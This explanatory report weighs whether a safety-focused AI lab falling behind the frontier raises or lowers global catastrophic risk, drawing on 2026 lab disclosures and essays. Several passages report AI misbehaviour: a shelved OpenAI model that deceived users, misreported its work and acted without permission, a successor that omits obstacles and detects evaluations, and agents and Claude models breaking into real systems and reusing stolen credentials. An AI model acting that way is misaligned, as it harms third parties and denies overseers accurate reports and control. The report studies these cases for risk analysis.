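# Capability stalls at safety-focused AI labs and their effect on global risk

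## What a capability stall is

A capability stall is a lasting failure by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to improve its models fast enough to reach or stay near the frontier, the level of the most capable AI models at a given date. Any developer can stall, but this report focuses on safety-focused labs, which state that preventing AI catastrophe is a main purpose and make some sacrifices for it. In this field, catastrophe means harm on the scale of civilisation, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems more capable than people.

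Some of these labs exist because their founders thought that advanced AI might go catastrophically wrong and that other people would build it regardless. On that view, a careful developer does more good near the front of the field, where it can study the most capable systems and influence its rivals, than by staying out. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is the best-known example of such a lab. A safety-focused lab falling behind is bad for everyone if this reasoning is sound, but may be harmless or even welcome if it isn't.

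### A moving standard

The frontier moves quickly, so a lab can improve its models every year and still stall. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, publishes a composite Intelligence Index of AI models. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about level with GPT-6 Astra, the company's top model in September. A developer that had matched GPT-6 Astra in September and made no further progress would have been about eight points behind the leader by mid-November.

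"Near the frontier" has no exact cutoff. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, an evaluation of multi-step professional work, though OpenAI left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in for Fable. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models are about level on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, where Anthropic had previously trailed. The order at the top therefore depends on the measure. A lab has stalled if it drops out of the leading group on most measures and shows no sign of coming back, but not if it trails by a few points on one index for a few months. How long a gap must persist to count as "lasting" is a matter of judgement, but the threshold is surely between a month and a year, given that OpenAI replaced its top model in under three months.

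### How a lab stalls

One way a lab can stall is by lacking usable training data. Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text and code, then usually refine it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. How capable the model becomes depends on the amount and quality of its training material as well as on computing power, so a lab with less usable data gets less out of each extra chip. Such a lab may have ruled out certain sources on principle, or it may be unable to afford the licensed text and expert-written exercises that its rivals buy.

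A lab can also stall because its agents are unreliable. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human help. Errors compound over those steps. If any mistake ruins the job, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step job about 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90% of the time. Real agents catch and fix some of their mistakes, which reduces this effect, but two models that perform almost equally on short questions can still differ greatly on tasks that take a day. Unreliable agents also slow research. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level, as thezvi reports. A lab whose agents lose track of a task after an hour gets much less of this help in building its next model.

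A lab can also stall for lack of money. Few organisations can afford the computing power for frontier training, and a lab has to fund it through customers or investors. A lab that has fallen behind struggles to keep customers because the price of a given level of capability drops so fast. On the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at $1.01 per task, against $6.24 for the older model. A stall that begins with thin data or unreliable agents can therefore lead to a shortage of money, which makes the original problem harder to fix. Investors will sometimes fund a lab that has no sales. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 "neolabs", independent research labs started over two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion although fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

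### Pauses, abstention and alignment roadblocks

From outside, a stall is an absence: month after month without a competitive model. Other situations look much the same.

In a voluntary pause, a lab stops work it could have continued and intends to resume. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted certain frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It restarted a large RL run on 28 August. A paused lab keeps its people, chips and methods, so it can return to the frontier if it does not wait too long. At the pace of AI progress in autumn 2026, a year-long pause would probably have become a stall.

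Other labs never tried to compete at the frontier, so how far they trail Claude or GPT is the wrong measure of their success. Conjecture, for example, is a start-up that works on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend). It has investigated an architecture called Cognitive Emulation, which Singh describes as a design that would limit a system's capabilities and have it reason in ways people can understand and control. The absence of such a lab from the frontier also changes less than a stall at a frontier lab would, because no rival, customer or government was counting on it to be there.

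An alignment roadblock, in which a lab can build a stronger model but cannot make it safe enough to use or sell, is harder to tell from a stall. The clearest public case is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not do so because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

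Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or had not done. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that a different model caused that pause.

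Some of the trouble seems to have come from OpenAI's progress on what Jain called "model laziness", a tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. Mint describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. These aims could conflict, because an agent that gives up less readily finishes more work but is also more likely to push past a limit that somebody set on purpose. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there’s a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). A lab in a capability stall has the opposite problem, because its agents are not persistent or competent enough.

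OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only seven weeks after the shelving, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It is less clear whether OpenAI had solved the problem. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra performs much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but is more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. Honest reporting was one of two areas where Jain had faulted GPT-6.1 Astra. In the card, which thezvi quotes at length, OpenAI also reports more signs that the model can tell when it is being evaluated, which makes good scores harder to trust. OpenAI seems to have resumed releases by returning to roughly its September standard, with a slightly lower standard for reporting.

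One way to separate these cases is to imagine that the lab drops every safety restriction overnight. OpenAI could have shipped GPT-6.1 Astra the next morning. A paused lab could restart its training runs. A stalled lab would have nothing stronger to ship, even if its own restrictions caused the stall, because it would still have to gather the data, train the model and raise the money. Outsiders can seldom run this test, and a lab has some reason to misstate the answer, because investors would rather hear that a model is too dangerous to release than that it does not exist. We have mostly OpenAI's word that its shelved model was stronger, though the company's quick return to the leading group makes the claim believable.

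The difference also matters for risk because a lab at an alignment roadblock still has the stronger model on its servers, where staff may use it or thieves may steal it, while a stalled lab has no such model. According to Rai, Jain said that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests that a model can fail that bar and still be good enough for internal work. OpenAI may also check models before internal use, since it describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that can block a model at that stage.

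### Degrees of safety focus

A safety-focused lab has safety as a stated purpose and is willing to make sacrifices for it. Developers meet these two criteria to different degrees. OpenAI is not the usual example, yet it gave up an October launch on safety grounds. The labs in the table below all give safety a central place in their stated purpose but have little else in common.

| Lab | Place of safety in its stated purpose | Distance from the frontier in late 2026 |
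|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Central, but pursued by selling frontier models | None: first on the Artificial Analysis index in November |
| Safe Superintelligence | Built into its only planned product | Unknown: no product as of July |
| LawZero | The reason the organisation exists | Large, by choice |
| Conjecture | Central to its research on bounded systems | Large, and its main design did not aim to close it |

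Anthropic has both a safety mission and ordinary commercial ambitions. Bloomberg reported that, days before its stock-market debut, Anthropic was competing fiercely with OpenAI for business customers. Two weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow frontier development so that safety measures could keep up. LawZero, by contrast, is a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to work on AI that is safe by design, without autonomous agents.

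Outsiders can't tell from the public record whether Safe Superintelligence is close to the frontier or badly stalled, because the lab sells nothing and they have no model to test. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities across a broad range of tasks. Singh quotes its website as promising "one goal and one product". The lab intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, so it has plainly not given up on the frontier. In July 2026 it was planning to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

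### The question

If a safety-focused lab stalls, is an AI catastrophe more or less likely than if it had kept pace?

A stall's effect on risk is the difference between the risk after the lab stalls and what the risk would have been if the lab had stayed at the front. Risk may well climb in the years after a stall because the rest of the field keeps advancing, and still be lower than it would have been with one more lab at the front. A rising trend therefore does not show that the stall did harm. A world in which the lab had never existed is also the wrong comparison, since a lab that stalls may already have trained researchers, published methods and spurred on its competitors.

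"Kept pace" is also ambiguous. The lab might have stayed at the frontier with its rules intact, through a better research idea or a more patient investor, or it might have stayed there by dropping the rules. If it dropped them, the comparison mixes the effect of falling behind with the effect of giving up caution, and a stall could look good merely because the alternative was a reckless lab. The cleaner comparison holds the lab's caution fixed and varies only its success. That scenario is harder to imagine when the lab's caution caused the stall, and it is fair to ask separately what would have happened if the lab had dropped its rules.

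A capability stall can affect both the risk from the stalled lab, whose weaker models are less able to cause a catastrophe, and the risk from everyone else. Researchers use the term "hazard" for the rate at which catastrophe occurs given that it has not yet occurred, and the hazards from different labs add up. If a stall lowers the lab's own hazard by *a* and raises the hazard from everyone else by *b*, the total changes by *b* − *a*, so the stall makes the world safer only if *a* is larger than *b*.

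To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a lab that keeps pace contributes a hazard of 0.2% a year and all other developers together contribute 1.8%, for a total of 2.0%. A stall cuts the lab's own share to zero. The world is then safer if the others stay at 1.8%, but more dangerous if they rise to 2.1%, which could happen because they lose research they had relied on or a competitor whose standards they had felt obliged to match. *b* can also be negative, because the others may feel able to slow down when they have one fewer rival.

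The stalled lab's harmlessness determines *a*, the direct reduction in risk, but not *b*, the effect of the stall on rivals' behaviour. It also tends to make *a* look larger than it is, because *a* should be measured from the hazard the lab would have posed at the frontier with its precautions in place, which may have been small for a careful lab. The more careful the lab, the smaller the direct gain from its stall, and the smaller the change in rivals' behaviour needed to cancel that gain.

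## The view that a stall lowers risk

People who would welcome a stall think that a safety-focused lab is more dangerous than its reputation suggests, and that its presence near the frontier makes its rivals go faster. They expect a stall to remove a substantial amount of risk from the lab itself and to leave the risk from everyone else about the same or lower.

Katja Grace makes much of this argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), where she complained that people worried about extinction had dismissed slowing AI almost without discussion. The usual reason for dismissing it is that someone more reckless will build it first. Grace examined this reason with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player spends one unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. If building carries no other danger, it is the better choice whatever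 the other player does. Grace then added a chance that any building destroys everything both players own. At 50%, a player's best move is to copy the other. With her payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never the better choice if it is above 90%. The numbers are invented, but the game shows that having a rival is not always a reason to race. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), Grace added that the AI itself may win an AI race.

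Grace wanted to slow the whole field. Her case applies to a single lab's stall only if the stall slows other developers too, or at least doesn't speed them up.

### One developer fewer

If a stalled lab cannot build frontier models, there is one fewer lab that could have an accident with one. Grace argues that if superhuman agents are likely to have unacceptable values whoever builds them, their developers' good intentions matter very little.

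Some evidence of how much risk a careful lab adds comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor Irregular, it did have internet access, and in six runs Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

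Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with a matching web address and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued even though its written reasoning identified the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner, to reach more of that company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

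Anthropic at first described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later changed its mind. In a fuller assessment, it disclosed a fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most re-runs. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

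Anthropic's admirers should worry that the company missed the incidents despite trying hard. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had frozen changes to its RL environments for a month to repair them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Pre-release audits gave no warning either, and the January breach went unnoticed until August. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, since its review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In another lapse, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on some 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to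 The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

A careful lab therefore still poses some hazard, partly from safety work itself, because testing for dangerous skills means running models with their safeguards off. But the breaches are weak evidence that the hazard is large. Nobody has reported a catastrophe or anything near one. The models kept to the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. The breaches also don't show whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals, since a lab that never searches its transcripts won't find any breaches to disclose. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two labs' disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

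A stall might not have prevented the breaches in the July disclosure. The models relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and the earliest breach involved a model from January, so a lab ten months behind the frontier in November could have had the same accident. A stall removes this kind of risk only if the lab falls far behind the frontier or stops running such tests.

Defenders of the lab can reply that a small hazard is not worth removing if doing so disturbs anything else. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's confidential data, agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Critics care more about the models that come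 next, and so do some of Anthropic's own staff. In a post quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. His figure covers all developers, so it doesn't isolate Anthropic's share, but it is hard to accept it and still treat a leading lab's future hazard as negligible.

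### Less pressure on rivals

The argument that safety-focused labs accelerate the race starts with work done before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei and several of his future Anthropic colleagues led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In January 2020 some of them published the "scaling laws", which describe how a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Critics say this showed every competitor how to build better models. The standard defence is that someone else would soon have discovered the same thing. Critics reply that Google invented the transformer, the design GPT is based on, but did not commit fully to large language models until ChatGPT alarmed its executives in late 2022.

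Even if the critics are right about that period, a stall in 2026 would not undo the spread of the scaling laws. The case that a stall lowers risk depends on whether a safety-focused lab near the front still makes its rivals go faster.

People argued over this in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and claimed that it beat GPT-4 on several benchmarks. A year earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not wish to speed up capabilities progress and that it had held back its first Claude model in 2022. Some supporters had taken this as a sign that the company would stay slightly behind the frontier. They now feared that OpenAI would rush to release its next model and spend less time on safety testing.

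Defenders of the release questioned how OpenAI could launch its next model sooner in response. OpenAI needed a better model than Claude 3, so it could hardly cut training. It could cut red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour before launch, but few people expected the next model to be catastrophic, and a botched launch might have led to more testing afterwards. The alignment team's members could not easily switch to capabilities work, though OpenAI could still direct new chips and hires away from safety. A rival might also learn something from seeing that a result was possible. One defender guessed that this could bring dangerous AI forward by three months at worst. Others dismissed the benchmark claims as advertising, since GPT-4 was already a year old.

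The defenders were probably right about Claude 3 taken alone. The critics' better point is that the same defence works for almost any single release, while the effects of many releases add up. In October 2024 Anthropic released an agent that could operate a computer, and by November 2026 the company had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. A company in that position is unlikely to be a minor influence on its rivals' schedules.

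Anthropic now accepts that its knowledge could speed up other developers. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said publishing it would risk giving others "a roadmap" to go faster. A stalled lab would have less of this knowledge to leak, although the redactions show that Anthropic is trying to prevent leaks.

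The best objection is that other companies would still be racing. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would lead Google by only two points in the November ranking. Critics can answer that competitive pressure varies, and that a company defending a narrow lead against one close rival has a little more room to delay a launch than one chasing a leader. This effect seems real but modest. In formal models, having fewer competitors does not always make a race safer.

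### A race with less legitimacy

Critics also argue that a respected lab makes building superintelligence look acceptable. An engineer with doubts can reason that the people most worried about it are building it too, and a politician can take the lab's safety policies as proof that the industry has the danger under control. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon issued their own versions. Supporters thought rivals were copying good practice, while critics took the policies as agreement among the companies that it was fine to keep scaling. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while paying too little attention to harms from existing products.

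On this argument, a safety-focused lab's good reputation makes the AI race harder to oppose, so opposition would become easier if the lab were no longer among the leaders. Newport reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who resigned in September 2026, accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". That accusation would be easier to press if none of the leading companies could claim to be the responsible one.

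But a lab at the frontier can also use its good reputation to argue against the race. When Amodei called in September for developers to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The same appeal from a lab that had fallen behind would have looked self-serving.

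Critics reply that Anthropic has kept accelerating. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI assistance. This suggests that a lab can sincerely call for a slowdown and still be one of the main reasons the field is moving fast. It doesn't prove bad faith, because most of that period came before Amodei's appeal. It is unclear how much weight to give the legitimacy argument, because nobody has measured how many engineers, investors or officials would think differently if Anthropic were not at the frontier.

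### Talented people leave capabilities work

Safety-focused labs can hire people who would refuse to work for an ordinary AI company. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character. He explains the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. His job is not capabilities work, but critics say that many people who join out of concern about safety end up improving the product. If such a lab stalled, some of them might stop working on frontier AI altogether.

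Grace's essay also includes a more elaborate model, in which two developers divide their effort between capabilities and safety, and half of what one learns about safety also protects the other. In one scenario, one developer puts everything into capabilities. The other still does best to put everything into safety, even though this gives up any chance of winning, because a rival winning with some protection is better than either side winning with hardly any. If a stall pushed staff into safety work that rivals could use, the stalled lab might therefore be better off even if it lost the race. The result depends heavily on the 50% figure, however, and Grace says the model is sensitive to its assumptions.

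The obvious objection is that skilled engineers have other offers, and a rival frontier lab may well be the highest bidder. Where departing staff go is an empirical question, but the argument can still hold if some of them take their skills to a less careful employer, as long as enough others leave the field to outweigh the harm.

Another objection is that people who care about safety do more good inside a frontier lab. Grace thinks people overrate the benefit of having someone who shares their values in the job, though she says she would "still pay a lot to be in the room". Anthropic's spring security drive supports the objection a little, since the company moved researchers from model training to safeguards without having to stall first.

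### What the view has to assume

The view depends above all on rivals not simply absorbing the lab's customers, chips and staff. As a rough model, suppose that hazard is proportional to resources, that rivals absorb a fraction *f* of what the lab loses, and that each unit of resources creates *k* times as much hazard at a rival as at the lab. If the lab's hazard was *h*, the stall removes *h* and adds *fkh*, so it lowers total risk only if *fk* is less than 1. If rivals are twice as dangerous per unit, the stall lowers risk only if they absorb less than half. If they are no more dangerous than the lab, it lowers risk as long as they absorb less than everything the lab loses.

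The view is therefore easier to hold for people who see little difference between a safety-focused lab and its competitors, as many of the lab's critics do. To hold it, someone who thinks the lab is five times as careful as its competitors must also believe that at least four-fifths of the lab's resources would leave the frontier.

That condition is hard to meet. If a lab that rents its chips fails, the cloud company can rent them to somebody else. The lab's customers can buy a capable model from OpenAI or Google with little loss of quality. The critics' case is stronger on funding, because a prominent failure could frighten investors away from the whole field. A general fall in funding is one of the kinds of slowdown that Grace had in mind.

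The view also assumes that a delay would be useful. Grace reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that if the more careful labs held back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. She answers that an extra year is worth having because safety research continues, governments change and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did in February 2020. Some of her opponents fear that a pause in progress would let computing power accumulate and make the next advance more abrupt. A single lab's stall would probably delay progress by much less than a year, so even on Grace's reasoning the benefit would be small unless other developers slowed down too.

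## The view that a stall raises risk

People who fear a stall expect the rest of the field to continue at much the same speed but with less care. They reason that somebody will build powerful AI whatever one lab does, and that the developers at the frontier decide how to train and release it. A careful lab at the frontier makes those decisions for its own models and sets standards that its rivals copy. If it stalls, less careful developers make the decisions, with no careful competitor to keep up with.

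This argument depends heavily on the claim about copying, which is its weakest part. In the earlier invented example, the lab contributed a hazard of 0.2% a year and everyone else 1.8%. Even if rivals absorbed none of the stalled lab's resources, a rise of one-ninth in their own hazard would cancel the benefit of the stall. If they absorbed enough to replace half of the lost hazard, a further rise of about 6% would cancel the rest. A lab with modest influence over its rivals could therefore reduce risk through them by more than it adds directly.

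### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the first full statement of the argument. The company thought developers might use around 1,000 times as much computing power for their largest models within five years, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade above 10%. It feared that competition would lead companies or nations to deploy systems they could not trust, and neither this fear nor the forecasts depended on whether Anthropic took part.

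Anthropic's main reason for working at the frontier was safety research, since some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It also wanted an organisation that could quickly put new safety research into real systems. It admitted that this created a difficult trade-off. Safety research might speed up dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

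How much harm a stall would do depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Anthropic said that if existing techniques are nearly good enough, the stakes of anything it does are much lower. If alignment is hard but achievable, the company saw its main job as finding safe ways to train powerful systems and spreading them, and a stall would do the most harm in this case. If alignment is practically impossible, its job would be to gather the evidence and persuade the world to stop. Being at the frontier might make a lab's warnings more convincing, but the lab would also be building the systems it was warning about.

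Anthropic said it would act as though the worst case might be true until it had good evidence otherwise. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, judges the company against that promise and concludes that people should treat it as an ordinary lab racing on capabilities. If that is right, a stall at Anthropic would remove a competitor much like the others, and the argument that a stall raises risk would fail before the question of copying arose.

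Anthropic's chief executive has since made the case for building AI more bluntly, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building it deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" (Amodei, 2026). In late 2026, it is hard to dispute that others would build it anyway, at least if only one lab stalled, because OpenAI and Google are so close behind Anthropic.

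How much the developer's care matters is more debatable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it and never explains how Anthropic would notice that it could no longer build AI safely. The developer's choices plainly matter for misuse and for accidents like Anthropic's own breaches, but nobody knows whether good practice is enough for systems much more capable than people.

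### How rivals come to copy

Amodei calls his theory of influence a "race to the top", meaning that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, that its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry, and that good practices attract staff whom other companies also want. He doesn't mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's best evidence concerns recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since frontier labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, but it is one executive's account of his own success. Thezvi suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give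 other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

This account explains why a stall might weaken a lab's influence. A lab far behind attracts fewer of the people its rivals want, so its rivals have less reason to match it. Amodei says the race to the top works best for the leading company, though it still works to some extent for others. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

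Thezvi uses these two concessions to argue against him. Anthropic's rivals feel drawn to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their practices, which is a bad trade-off if even the best practices are inadequate. And if a lab can also exert influence from second place, it has less justification for leading. This is a good objection to leading, but it doesn't make a stall harmless. A lab in second place still competes for the same customers and researchers, while a lab that is a year behind mostly does not.

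### Amodei's plan to slow down

By September 2026 Amodei thought caution within each company was no longer enough. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if used well.

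He proposed that frontier developers begin by embedding outside evaluators, such as METR staff, with the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not suppress a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

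Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Such an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law, so they would need an exemption from the US government. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for these agreements, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI's self-improvement, which Amodei likened to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles but can't show whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering users' questions.

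Anthropic committed only to the evaluators and, as Infobae points out, did not promise to slow its own training. Amodei's reason, in the outlet's paraphrase, is that a company that slows down alone gives the advantage to whoever doesn't. On his theory, it would also lose some of its influence over the others, so it could no longer persuade anyone to join the slowdown. A coordinated slowdown, he wrote, would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

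Many people in the industry reason the same way. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow development alone. Anthropic endorsed the statement and Amodei signed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting even though all would gain from cooperating.

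This reasoning can excuse almost anything, because if a lab needs its lead to do good, there is never a right moment to give the lead up. Karpf (2026), in "Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?", observes that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei replies that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

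### What other AI leaders said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on the day the essay appeared. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later qualified this, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model involved.

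Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had reached a similar position six days before Amodei published. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His essay makes it harder to argue that a careful lab led its rivals. OpenAI's leaders may have wanted to slow down because their own agents had attacked Hugging Face, whether or not Anthropic asked them to. Altman also said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

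The US government was less receptive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a few days earlier that America could not pause because China would not, and President Trump rejected the slowdown after Amodei proposed it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's Global Times calling the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Every part of Amodei's plan after the evaluators needs governments, so the support of rival executives was not enough to carry out the whole plan.

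### Frameworks and evaluators

The spread of safety frameworks such as the Responsible Scaling Policy is an older test of whether rivals copy a lab's safety practices. In March 2023, six months before it published that policy, Anthropic said that it planned to develop models beyond certain capability thresholds only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later issued their own versions of the policy. The similarity of the documents makes some copying likely, though pressure from governments or staff could also have led the two labs to issue them.

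It is less clear that the companies copied any behaviour along with the documents. Anthropic itself loosened its policy in a 2026 rewrite. Discussing Amodei's proposals for legislation, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law, and kept its real policy in a separate document. A company can easily publish a framework and then interpret it leniently.

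OpenAI's pledge on evaluators is better evidence of influence, because Altman said he would match a specific proposal. Amodei wrote that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. An accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in late September also encouraged similar steps across the industry.

OpenAI seems to have copied Anthropic's promise within hours, but both companies then seem to have fallen short of it. In early December thezvi wrote that the labs were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised, because the labs had intellectual property to protect and found the arrangement expensive and annoying. Anthropic had already redacted much of the evidence behind METR's October assessment for fear of helping competitors.

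Even full access might not change much. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by the company can threaten it with little more than publicity.

### When safety costs speed

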